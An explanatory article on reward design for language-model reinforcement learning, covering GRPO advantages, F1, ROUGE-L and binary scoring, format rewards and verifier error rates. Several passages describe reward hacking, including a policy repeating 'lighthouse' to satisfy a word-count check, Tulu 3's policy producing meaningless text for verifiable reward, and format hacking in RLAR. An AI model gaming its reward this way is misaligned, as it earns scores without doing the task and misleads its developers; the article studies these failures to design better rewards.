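# Rule-based rewards for mixed tasks in language-model reinforcement learning: F1, ROUGE-L and binary scoring

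## How a scoring rule trains a language model

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program makes an attempt, receives a number (the reward) that rates the attempt, and changes so that highly rated attempts become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models late in training, once the model can already produce fluent text. If a correct answer is stored, a few lines of fixed code can compute the reward by comparing the model's answer with it. Training on scores that a program can check in this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

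The scoring rule should depend on the form of the answer. The answer to a sum is either right or wrong, but a reply to a question with three correct options can be partly right, and a good summary will rarely match the reference summary word for word. A training run that mixes these tasks therefore needs several rules. Commonly, mathematics gets a binary reward (1 for a correct answer, 0 for any other), questions with several correct options get an F1 score, and generated text gets a ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with a reference text. All of these scores feed into the same training step.

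### One training step

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and so to every possible response. Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, each paired with a reference answer. For each prompt, the system samples a group of complete responses, called rollouts, from the policy. Because sampling is random, rollouts for the same prompt differ, and on a moderately difficult problem some end in the right answer and some do not. The scoring code finds the final answer in each rollout, compares it with the reference answer and returns a score. The training algorithm then computes an advantage for each rollout, which measures how much better or worse it scored than the rest of its group. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage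 more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less probable. The next step samples its rollouts from the updated policy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the training run for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. Only the scoring code used the reference answers, which were never part of the policy's input, so this kind of training can strengthen only what the policy already produces occasionally.

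That run used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward, and compares each response's score with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and compares each score with the group's average instead. Clipping and a KL penalty keep the update small. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability by more than a set fraction per round. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that with the usual fraction of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The KL penalty penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of itself. Some recipes, including the one in *DAPO*, omit it.

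### The advantage in numbers

For a rollout with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$ rollouts, the GRPO advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If a model produces eight rollouts for a mathematics problem with a binary reward and one is correct, the mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), about 0.331. The correct rollout's advantage is (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each wrong rollout's advantage is (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the one large positive advantage balances the seven small negative ones. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) gives the general form. If a share p of the group is correct, a correct rollout gets √((1−p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). With seven correct out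 of eight, each correct rollout gets about +0.38 and the wrong one gets about −2.65.

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by G. Software that divides by G − 1 returns about +2.47 and −0.35 for the same group. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice of divisor among the things the estimate depends on.

When the score covers only the final answer, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Training therefore makes correct steps less likely when the last line contains a mistake, and makes faulty reasoning more likely when it ends in a lucky guess. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in scale, so rewards of 10 and 0 yield the same advantages as 1 and 0. This matters when a run combines tasks with different score ranges.

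A rare correct rollout gets a large advantage, but the group as a whole changes the weights most when half its rollouts are correct. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, without clipping or the KL penalty, the group's gradient equals √(p(1−p)) times the difference between the average directions of the correct and wrong rollouts, where p is the fraction that are correct. The factor is 0.33 when one rollout in eight is correct and 0.5 when four are. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) derives an upper bound on the gradient that is likewise proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards.

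### Groups without a learning signal

When none or all of the eight rollouts are correct, the factor is zero. Every reward equals the mean, so every numerator in the formula is zero. The standard deviation in the denominator is also zero, so the code must avoid dividing by it. *TRCA* (2026) sets the advantage to zero, while *OR Else* sets a small minimum for the standard deviation. With either method, the scores contribute nothing to the update. A KL penalty, if the recipe has one, still acts on such a group, but it carries no information about the answers.

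With a binary reward, all G rollouts in a group get the same score when they all fail or all succeed. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, these outcomes have probabilities (1−p)^G and p^G. At a 5% success rate, a group of eight is all wrong with probability 0.95^8, or 66%, so about two-thirds of groups use eight rollouts each and provide no training signal. The table lists the share of groups with identical scores for other cases. *DeepSeek-R1* and *DAPO* used groups of 16, and *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64.

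| Success rate on the prompt | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |

Prompts in a real dataset differ in difficulty, so more groups have identical scores than the table shows for the same average success rate. For example, if the policy never solves half of the prompts and solves the other half 10% of the time, the average is still 5%, but 72% of groups of eight have identical scores.

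Such groups are common early in training and on hard tasks, where every rollout fails, and again once a task is nearly mastered, as *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes. In *DAPO*'s runs, the share of prompts with only correct rollouts kept growing during training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86 across training checkpoints between the share of problems with no correct rollout and the model's relative performance. That correlation is hard to interpret because a weaker model fails more problems, whatever the cause of its weakness.

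The best-known remedy is dynamic sampling, from *DAPO*, which discards groups with identical scores and draws more prompts until the batch is full. When the team added it as the last of several changes, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any single change. But generating the discarded rollouts still takes computing time. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) calculates that a prompt with success rate p needs an expected 1/(p(1−p)) − 1 rollouts to produce both a success and a failure, or about 20 when p is 5%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that the filter tends to discard very hard and very easy prompts, which biases training toward prompts of medium difficulty. According to *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), on the hard prompts that remain, filtering amplifies the push against wrong answers much more than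 the push toward right ones.

A graded score can avoid the problem without any filter, because it can give different rewards to rollouts that a binary score treats the same. Suppose a question has three correct options and none of eight rollouts selects exactly those three. One rollout selects two correct options and nothing else, two select one correct option and nothing else, and five select only wrong options. A binary score gives all eight a reward of zero. Set F1 combines precision (the share of the selected options that are correct) with recall (the share of the correct options that were selected), and it gives 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and five zeros. The mean is 0.225 and the standard deviation is 0.303, so the advantages are about +1.90, +0.91 twice and −0.74 five times. The policy therefore moves toward the more complete answer, even though no rollout was fully correct.

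With a graded reward, a difference too small for any reader to notice can affect the update as strongly as the difference between right and wrong. If seven summaries have a ROUGE-L score of 0.30 and one has 0.31, the seven get an advantage of −0.38 and the other gets +2.65, the same as for seven failed solutions and one correct one.

### From learned reward models to rules

Developers first used reinforcement learning on language models to make replies more helpful and less harmful, and fixed code cannot check either property. They therefore collected human comparisons between replies and used them to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which reply people would prefer. Even *DeepSeekMath*, which dealt only with mathematics, scored its rollouts with a learned model, though a correctness rule had supplied that model's training labels. A learned scorer overrates some replies,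 and a policy that trains against it for long enough drifts toward them.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, gave reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) its name. It kept the existing training objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function that gave 10 points to an answer that passed the check and 0 to any other. The team used PPO to train on roughly 30,000 prompts, drawn from two mathematics collections, GSM8K and MATH, and from instructions with constraints that code can test. Test performance rose in each of the three domains, but the average over all the team's evaluations did not always rise. The team also tried adding the reward model's score to the verifiable reward, but the verifiable reward alone worked better.

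Two months later *DeepSeek-R1* combined rules with GRPO on a far larger scale. The reward for R1-Zero was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score for placing the reasoning between set tags. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of reasoning tasks because policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. The final R1 model did train on learned reward models for general requests, which no rule could score, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement-learning stage. DeepSeek limited their use because, as a plot in the appendix shows, the learned reward keeps rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, falls.

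By 2026 RLVR is the default for mathematics and code, where answers can be checked almost unambiguously, and most of the open questions concern its use beyond these tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) applies it to open-domain question answering, where a match with the reference answer is a noisier sign of success. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) applies GRPO with verified rewards to external tool calls. For agent tasks with many steps, *TRCA* adds judgements of individual steps, which can distinguish rollouts even when they all have the same outcome. Learned scores also remain in use. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large model from the Chinese company StepFun, describes a training framework that combines verifiable signals with preference feedback.

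### Goal, metric and reward

A model's "score" can mean the goal, the evaluation metric or the training reward. The goal is the behaviour that the developers want, such as correct answers to the questions people ask. The evaluation metric is the number they use to judge the model, preferably on prompts it did not see in training. The training reward is the number that enters the advantage formula. A metric only needs to rank models fairly, but a reward must also distinguish between the rollouts within a group and keep measuring the right thing while the policy adapts to it over thousands of steps.

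An experiment by Jayadas and colleagues shows that a higher reward does not always mean more correct answers. They trained a model of 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions with a search tool under three rewards: exact match, token F1 (partial credit for shared words), and token F1 with a floor of 0.1 for answers that share no word with the reference but have the proper format. At the first measurement, all three runs answered between 4.5% and 4.8% of the training questions exactly right, yet their average rewards were 0.045, 0.072 and 0.113. Later, in the runs with one of the three random seeds, the reward with the floor reached the highest peak, 0.358, but the lowest peak rate of exact answers, 20.5%. Plain token F1 peaked at a reward of 0.314 and a rate of 21.9%. The difference in exact answers is small and comes from one seed, but the initial difference in reward between the two token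 F1 runs is due entirely to formatting. Reward curves from runs with different rewards are not comparable, and the team instead ranked its runs by exact match on held-out questions.

The metric and the reward can also differ in how many attempts they cover. Developers often evaluate by Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts succeeds, while the usual reward scores each attempt alone. Thrampoulidis and colleagues try to correct this mismatch. A policy that always solves a tenth of the problems and never the others has an average binary reward of 0.1, and so does a policy with a 10% chance of solving each problem. But the first scores 10% on Pass@10, and the second scores about 65%.

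Reward hacking is a rise in reward without an improvement in the behaviour the reward was meant to measure. Suppose a prompt asks for a description of a harbour that contains the word "lighthouse" three times, and the scoring code only counts the word. A rollout of just "lighthouse lighthouse lighthouse" earns full marks. If the other seven rollouts in its group are real descriptions that miss the count, this one gets an advantage of +2.65, and later groups will contain more like it. The update raises the probability of whatever scored above its group, so hacking requires no intention to cheat. Hacking begins when training makes wrongly accepted answers more frequent; a single verifier error is not enough. *Tulu 3* documents a similar case, in which a policy trained on instructions with checkable constraints raised its verifiable reward with text that had no meaningful content. The KL penalty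 was 0.01, the weakest setting in that sweep.

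## Choosing a reward for each type of task

By reading a sample of prompts with their reference answers before training, a designer can catch many faulty rewards, such as one that only counts the word "lighthouse". The designer should be able to tell from the sample what form a correct answer takes, how many wordings are equally right, how useful a partly right answer is to the user, and what score the model would get for the worthless answer that is easiest to produce.

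### What to settle first

The form of the answer determines what the code can compare. The code can test a single value for equality, a set for shared members, an ordering for pairs in the right order, and a long text for shared word sequences. It is easy to compare the wrong units, such as words instead of whole list items. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) trains models to work with long documents. In one of its tasks, the model lists the numbered parts of a document that support a given sentence, and the reward is token F1. Suppose the reference answer is Part 1, Part 12 and Part 15. If the scorer splits answers at spaces, a rollout that names three wrong parts still earns 0.5, because three of its six words are "Part" and match the reference. If the scorer treats each line as one item, the same rollout earns 0.

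Rewards that compare words work best when only one wording is right. In *LegalOne*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a family of models for Chinese law. They used ROUGE, the family of overlap scores that includes ROUGE-L, to reward a model for reciting a statute, where any departure from the official text is an error. But to evaluate free legal writing, they replaced the benchmark's usual ROUGE score with a judge (a language model that grades answers), which they considered more reliable. When a short answer has several correct wordings, a list of accepted variants is often enough. The designer can also choose data that avoids ambiguous matches. Lv and colleagues kept questions for exact match only if the reference answer was short, because longer answers make matching ambiguous.

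Credit for a partly right answer should depend on how useful the answer is. A lawyer who receives two of the three applicable provisions has saved some work, but an invoice total with one wrong digit is useless. Some tasks suit a tolerance better than partial credit. LegalOne gives a predicted prison term, fine or probation period a reward of 1 if it is within 10% of the court's figure and 0 otherwise, which leaves room for judicial discretion. If the court imposed 36 months, a prediction of 39 months earns 1 and a prediction of 40 earns 0.

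The designer should then work out what reward a policy could earn without doing the task. Strategies to test include guessing at random, giving the same reply to every prompt, listing every option, leaving the answer empty and copying a passage from the prompt. In one numerical task in GoLongRL, the model checks tables for consistency and returns "No Error" if they agree, so a policy that always writes "No Error" is right on every sample with consistent tables. In another task, the model puts shuffled passages back in order and earns the share of pairs it orders correctly, so a random order earns 0.5 on average.

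A reward harms training when it scores a worthless answer above an honest attempt. On a question with three correct options out of six, selecting all six earns a set F1 of 0.67, while an honest attempt with one correct and one wrong option earns 0.4, so training moves the policy toward selecting everything. A high score for a worthless answer does no harm if every rollout in the group gets it, because subtracting the group's average cancels it.

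Random guesses matter for a similar reason. If each question has one correct answer, a policy that guesses at random gets at least one right in 90% of groups of eight answers when there are four options, and in 40% when there are 16. The update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. Li and colleagues gave their legal multiple-choice questions 16 options to reduce this noise.

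The table gives a reasonable starting choice for each form of answer.

| Correct answer | Reward | If the answer is partly right | Worthless answer to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number or formula | Binary, with a check for mathematical equivalence | 0 | The most frequent answer in the dataset |
| One option from a list | Binary | 0 | A random guess |
| Several options or identifiers | Set F1 | Partial credit | Every option at once |
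| A short phrase with few wordings | Exact match against a list of variants | 0 | The most frequent phrase |
| A short phrase with many wordings | Token F1 | Credit for shared words | Words that most answers contain |
| An ordering | Share of pairs in the right order | Partial credit | The order in the prompt |
| A table or record | F1 over individual fields | Partial credit | An empty record |
| A long text with one right wording | ROUGE-L | Partial credit | Stock phrases of the genre |
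| A long text with many good versions | ROUGE-L as a rough guide, or a judge | Partial credit | Sentences copied from the source |

### From rollout to score

In a mixed run, each sample carries a task label along with its prompt and reference answer, and the scoring code uses the label to choose a reward function. Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Agents-K1* to train a 4-billion-parameter model that extracts structured information from scientific papers. Their three labels cover named entities, relations between entities, and long nested records. An unknown label should stop the run. If the code silently falls back on a default function, the model may train on meaningless scores for days before anyone notices.

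The code then extracts the final answer, usually by looking for a marker that the prompt prescribes, such as a pair of tags, a label on its own line or a LaTeX box. A failure at this step can look like a failure of reasoning. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture that included the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH. GSM8K answers had to follow four hash marks, while MATH answers had to be in a LaTeX box. In three runs with learned reward models, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 32% to 0, while accuracy on MATH rose from 20% to between 36% and 73%. The models could still do arithmetic, but they put every answer in a box, which Feng and colleagues call format hacking. An extractor that accepted both markers would have produced a very different GSM8K score.

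A tolerant extractor can reward wrong answers. Lv and colleagues use a substring match for 1.6% of their samples, including questions whose answer is a single fixed word such as "support". The response "support or oppose" would pass that check. If a response contains several marked answers, the code needs a fixed rule, such as taking only the last one, so that the model does not gain by guessing more than once.

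Next, the code converts the extracted answer and the reference answer to the same format. Cao and colleagues lowercase each string and trim the spaces at its ends. "Graphene" then matches "graphene", but Co (cobalt) also matches CO (carbon monoxide). When the answer is a table, Lv and colleagues parse the model's JSON, a standard text format for structured data, before comparing it, so the order of the attributes does not affect the score. Some of this conversion can happen before training. Lv and colleagues rewrote their numerical reference answers as expressions that the mathematics checker can parse, and their ranking references as ordered lists.

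Suppose the reference answer is again Part 1, Part 12 and Part 15, and a rollout's marked answer has the lines "part 1" and "Part 12". The code extracts two items, and both match the reference after normalisation. Set F1 is twice the number of shared items divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes, which here is 2 × 2/(2 + 3), or 0.8.

That formula is undefined when both sets are empty. Cao and colleagues treat this case as a perfect match, which is correct when a paper contains no entity of the requested type. However, the rule can also reward an empty answer when the task is to extract a nested record. For these records, they compute F1 separately for each top-level field of the reference, ignore placeholders such as "N/A", and average the results. If the code treats a missing field as empty and four of a record's ten reference fields are blank, an empty answer gets an average F1 of 0.4.

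An answer that the code cannot parse should normally earn 0. If the code removed the rollout from its group instead, nothing would push the policy away from such output. A response that reaches the length limit before giving a final answer should normally earn 0 too, so the limit has to suit the task. LegalOne (Li et al.) allows 1,024 tokens for reciting a statute and 4,096 for listing every provision that applies to a case. Logging the share of unparseable answers for each task helps show whether a rise in reward comes from better answers or better formatting.

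### Format rewards

A format reward encourages the policy to write answers that the code can parse. It can be a gate, which gives the task score if the format is correct and 0 otherwise; a bonus, which adds a small amount for correct format; or a penalty, which subtracts an amount for incorrect format. DeepSeek used a bonus to train R1-Zero.

Cao and colleagues' reward gives 0.1 for the tags around the reasoning, 0.1 for the tags around the answer, and 0.1 if the answer is a valid JSON object (0.05 for other valid JSON). It then adds 0.7 times the F1 score. A correctly formatted response with no correct content therefore earns 0.3. They chose the format terms because a policy can learn them easily early in training.

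The choice affects how training treats tidy but worthless answers. Consider a group with one well-formed answer that has an F1 of 0.8, five well-formed answers that have an F1 of 0, and two answers that the code cannot parse and that earn no part of the bonus. The designs lead to these GRPO advantages:

| Design | Well-formed, F1 of 0.8 | Well-formed, F1 of 0 | Unparseable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
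| Bonus: 0.3 + 0.7 × F1 | +2.28 | +0.02 | −1.19 |
| Penalty of 1 | +1.71 | +0.27 | −1.53 |

The update makes the five worthless answers less likely with the gate, barely changes their probability with the bonus, and makes them more likely with the penalty.

Under GRPO, a format bonus and a format penalty have the same effect and differ only in strength. Subtracting 0.3 from every reward and dividing by 0.7 does not change the advantages, but it turns this bonus scheme into plain F1 with a penalty of 0.43 for unparseable answers. Once every rollout in a group is well formed, all three designs give identical advantages, because the format term is the same for the whole group.

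A gate provides no signal when no answer in a group has any correct content, because every rollout gets 0. A bonus would still teach the format in that case. A gate is therefore the safer default for a model that already follows the format most of the time, while a small bonus helps a model that does not. A large penalty is risky on hard problems, where serious attempts may be cut off at the length limit and then score lower than short, worthless answers.

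### How five systems assign rewards

Of the five systems described here, GoLongRL comes closest to the combination of F1, ROUGE-L and binary scoring for mathematics. Its dataset has 22,965 samples in nine task types.

| Task | Reward | Samples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a precise fact | Exact match | 7,908 | 34.4% |
| Comprehension and reasoning | Multiple-choice accuracy | 6,808 | 29.6% |
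| Finding every relevant item | Token F1 | 3,478 | 15.1% |
| Numerical reasoning | Mathematics checker | 3,054 | 13.3% |
| Extraction from several tables | Shared content divided by all content in either table | 937 | 4.1% |
| Clustering and rule induction | Substring match | 360 | 1.6% |
| Restoring an order | Share of pairs in the right order | 180 | 0.8% |
| Ranking by relevance | NDCG, which gives the top places the most weight | 120 | 0.5% |
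| Summarisation | ROUGE-L | 120 | 0.5% |

The first two tasks and the mathematics task, all scored right or wrong, make up 77% of the samples. This is partly because Lv and colleagues generated new questions only for the first two tasks, where binary rewards made the answers easy to verify automatically, and found little suitable source material for the four rarest. ROUGE-L is almost unused in training, since about half of random 128-prompt batches would contain no summary. The rewards also vary by different amounts within a group, so the team developed a normalisation method to balance them.

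LegalOne trains a model on five tasks in order of difficulty. The first is reciting statutes, and the second is listing every provision that applies to a set of facts. The reward for the second task is a soft-match F1 computed over whole provisions, where a provision counts as correct if its ROUGE score against a reference provision exceeds 0.5. This allows for small misquotations but also gives full credit for a provision with substantial errors. The third task, case analysis, is scored by accuracy on 16-option questions. For the fourth, predicting a court's judgment, a judge compares the prediction with the real outcome. The fifth is drafting legal documents, which a specially trained model scores against rubrics (lists of criteria).

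Agents-K1 uses F1 throughout but defines an item differently for each type of output. An entity is correct only if its type and name both match, and a relation only if the relation type, subject and object all match. In a nested record, each item is a value and its position in the record. This strictness suits a database, where a correct name under the wrong type is still an error.

*Omni-Thinker* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines rules with a judge to train one policy on mathematics, code, general questions and creative writing. Mathematics and code have binary rewards. For general questions, the prompt lists the correct answer among 15 plausible wrong ones, and the model must write out its choice in full instead of giving a letter. A string comparison can then score a question that would otherwise have many acceptable wordings. Li and colleagues report that including these candidates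 improved general reasoning more steadily than leaving the question fully open. For creative writing, the judge compares two responses and marks one as preferred, tied or not preferred.

RLAR automates the choice of reward. For each query, an agent based on GPT-5 decides whether its library contains a suitable scoring tool. If not, the agent writes a checker in Python or downloads a learned reward model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. For translation, the agent can write a tool that computes ROUGE or a similar overlap score. A separate module tests each new tool before it goes into the library.

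### Evidence that the choice matters

Trained with the same GRPO algorithm, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 62.2 on six long-document benchmarks with the GoLongRL data and 56.1 with data from an earlier project, QwenLong-L1.5. Lv and colleagues credit both broader data and more varied rewards, but these changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Nearly three-quarters of the difference comes from one retrieval benchmark, MRCR. The MRCR score rose from 40.7 to 67.5 between two versions of the GoLongRL dataset, when the team added samples for multi-hop reasoning and memory, which suggests that the data mattered more. None of the six benchmarks tests summarisation, so the comparison provides no evidence about ROUGE-L. To isolate the effect of the rewards, the team would have to train twice on the same samples, for example once with the nine rewards and once with exact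 match throughout.

The LegalOne and Omni-Thinker experiments do not test which reward suits each type of task. Adding the whole reinforcement-learning phase raised the 8-billion-parameter LegalOne model's score from 56.4 to 62.4 on JEC-QA, a set of questions from China's legal qualification exam, but this comparison does not show how much each of the five rewards contributed. Omni-Thinker mainly compares different task orders.

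Feng and colleagues varied the rewards while keeping the training data fixed. When they replaced the agent's choice of reward with a random draw from the finished library, performance fell on almost every test. This is direct evidence that rewards should match tasks, although a random draw is a weak baseline. The experiment shows that badly mismatched rewards do harm, but it doesn't show which of two plausible rewards, such as set F1 and exact match, is better.

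A comparison with hand-assigned rewards is more informative. The researchers used numeric matching for mathematics, unit tests for code, a learned reward model for conversation, and an equal mix of a learned model and BLEU, another text-overlap score, for translation. With these rewards, Qwen3-8B's average across all tests rose from 29.1 to 44.4, close to the 47.2 it reached with the agent's choices. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 37.8 to 33.6 with the hand-assigned rewards but rose to 41.7 with the agent's choices. The hand-assigned rewards also lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 60.5% to 42.4%, even though numeric matching is a standard reward for such problems. Feng and colleagues attribute the agent's advantage in mathematics and code to additional test cases and stricter format checks, which suggests that details of the scoring code can matter as much as the choice of metric.

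## Right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics

The answers 1/2, 0.5 and 50% are equal, but a program that compares strings of characters treats them as different. A binary reward for mathematics therefore needs a verifier that recognises equal answers in different notation. A widely used one is Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the verifiers from verl, a training framework, and the Qwen-Math project. The verl verifier mostly compares strings, while the other two also interpret LaTeX, the notation models usually use for formulas.

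### How a program compares two answers

The code first extracts the model's final answer, usually from the last LaTeX box in the response. It then parses the contents, turning a string such as "\frac{1}{2}" into a mathematical object (here, 1 divided by 2). Math-Verify must be configured with the notations to look for. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, set it to read each reference answer as either LaTeX or a plain expression, depending on how the dataset stored it, and to try both for the model's answer.

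Normalisation removes differences that don't affect the value, such as dollar signs, extra spaces and a final full stop. Some rules involve a guess about what the writer meant. For example, "1,234" may be one number or a pair of numbers. A rule that deletes units lets "12" match "12 cm", but it also lets "12 m" match "12 cm".

The verifier then compares the two objects symbolically. It can subtract one from the other and simplify the result. If that gives zero, as it does for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, the two are equal. No algorithm can settle every such question, so a verifier also needs a numerical test, which evaluates both expressions and accepts the answer if their values differ by less than a set tolerance.

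One of Cai and colleagues' examples shows why the later steps matter. Each of seven islands has treasure with probability 1/5, and the problem asks for the probability that exactly four of them do. The reference answer was 448/15625, and the model wrote 0.028672, which is the same number in decimal form (28672/1000000 reduces to 448/15625). An exact-match rule rejected the model's answer, but a numerical comparison accepted it.

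If the model had rounded its answer to 0.0287, the verdict would have depended on the tolerance. The rounded number is off by about 0.1%, so a relative tolerance of 1% accepts it and one of 0.01% rejects it. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 would be too loose, because it would also accept 0.02. Relative tolerances cause trouble with large whole numbers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes an audit by Xin that found a verifier accepting answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A relative tolerance of one part in 10,000 would have this effect. Whole numbers should match exactly, and the tolerance should apply only to decimals.

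Answers that are not single numbers need more care. The table gives some test cases.

| Reference answer | Model's answer | Equal? | What the verifier has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 448/15625 | 0.028672 | Yes | Convert the decimal to a fraction or compare values |
| 0 < x < 1 | (0, 1) | Yes | Read (0, 1) as an interval and not as a point |
| The interval (0, 1) | [0, 1] | No | Keep track of whether the endpoints belong |
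| {−3, 2} | x = 2 or x = −3 | Yes | Collect the solutions into a set and ignore their order |
| The point (2, 3) | (3, 2) | No | Keep the order |
| 3 hours | 180 minutes | Yes | Convert the units before comparing |
| 90° | 0.5π | Yes, for an angle | Know from the question that the answer is an angle |

Huang and colleagues give the last two pairs as typical of what hand-written rules miss. Whether a verifier accepts the other pairs can depend as much on its configuration as on the library. In Xin's audit, four configurations of common verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. A designer should therefore test pairs like these on the configuration that will score answers in training.

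### Why a nearly right number earns nothing

A reward could give partial credit according to how close a number is to the reference. Designers usually avoid this because numerical closeness is a poor guide to the quality of a solution. In the islands problem, a model might set up the calculation correctly but leave out the 35 ways of choosing four islands out of seven, giving an answer of about 0.0008. A reward based on distance would score that answer below a guess of 0.03 made with no calculation, because the guess is more than 20 times closer to the correct 0.028672.

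GRPO would make this worse, since it can turn a tiny difference in reward into a large difference in advantage. The policy would also learn to give rough estimates on hard problems, because they reliably earn some reward. Cai and colleagues add that many systems restrict the reward to 0 and 1 to make the verifier harder to exploit. With this restriction, a problem that no response in the group solves provides no learning signal. Partial credit for close answers makes sense when the task itself is to estimate something, but even then a fixed tolerance, like LegalOne's for prison terms, is often enough.

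### How often verifiers are wrong

A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts. Cai and colleagues counted both in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to 500 problems from the MATH dataset. A rule-based checker produced 52 false negatives and no false positives. A language model acting as judge produced 81 false negatives and 168 false positives. One of the judge's false positives was on a problem about the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. The response miscopied the sum and then printed a long row of empty boxes.

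*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger count. The team used a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to generate four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, then kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer but failed a rule-based checker called Prime Verifier. Two other language models re-examined these responses, and the team counted a response as a false negative only if both judged it correct. By this standard, 87,000 (38.5%) were false negatives. The team checked 200 of these by hand and disagreed with only one.

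The 38.5% is the share of rejected responses that were correct, whereas the false-negative rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejected. The team generated about a million responses, so the 87,000 are roughly 10% of the correct ones, or somewhat more if many responses had no box. This agrees fairly well with the other measurements. Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based verifiers on responses to problems from four training datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on the hardest dataset.

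In Xu and colleagues' data, false negatives were most often caused by natural language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Huang and colleagues found that verifiers rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers have more complicated forms. The rules do far worse outside mathematics, and Math-Verify recognised only 47% of correct answers to general science questions.

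Xu and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 5,000 difficult problems and found that Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of all rollouts during training. Early in training, it accepted no rollout for half of the prompts, while the language models that rechecked its verdicts found no correct rollout for only 35%. Nearly a third of the prompts for which Prime Verifier accepted nothing therefore had a correct answer that the policy could have learned from.

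### What random errors do to training

Let *r* be the true reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *r̃* be the reward that the verifier returns. Write *e* for the false-negative rate and *d* for the false-positive rate. A correct answer receives 1 with probability 1 − *e*, so its expected reward is 1 − *e*. A wrong answer receives 1 with probability *d*, so its expected reward is *d*. One formula covers both cases:

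$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = d + (1 - e - d)\, r$$

If the checker rejects correct answers with probability *e* = 0.2 and accepts wrong ones with probability *d* = 0.1, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones earn 0.1. These errors shrink the average difference between right and wrong from 1 to 1 − *e* − *d*, or 0.7. Subtracting the group's average reward removes the constant *d*. As long as *e* + *d* is below 1, correct answers still earn more on average, and training moves the policy in the right direction. When the sum is 1, correct and wrong answers earn the same on average, and above 1 wrong answers earn more. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the size of the advantages but not their sign.

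Verifier errors can still distort the update for a particular group. If two of eight answers are correct, each should get an advantage of +1.73. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of them, the other gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong answers.

By this formula, the model judge in Cai and colleagues' test performed poorly. It made 81 false-negative and 168 false-positive errors on 500 answers, but the error rates depend on how many answers were correct. If C answers were correct, *e* + *d* equals 81/C + 168/(500 − C). This sum is at least 0.96 for any C, so at least 96% of the difference between right and wrong answers was lost. If 300 answers were correct, the sum is 1.11, which means the judge accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The rule-based checker had no false positives, so with 300 correct answers its *e* would be 0.17 and 83% of the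 difference would remain.

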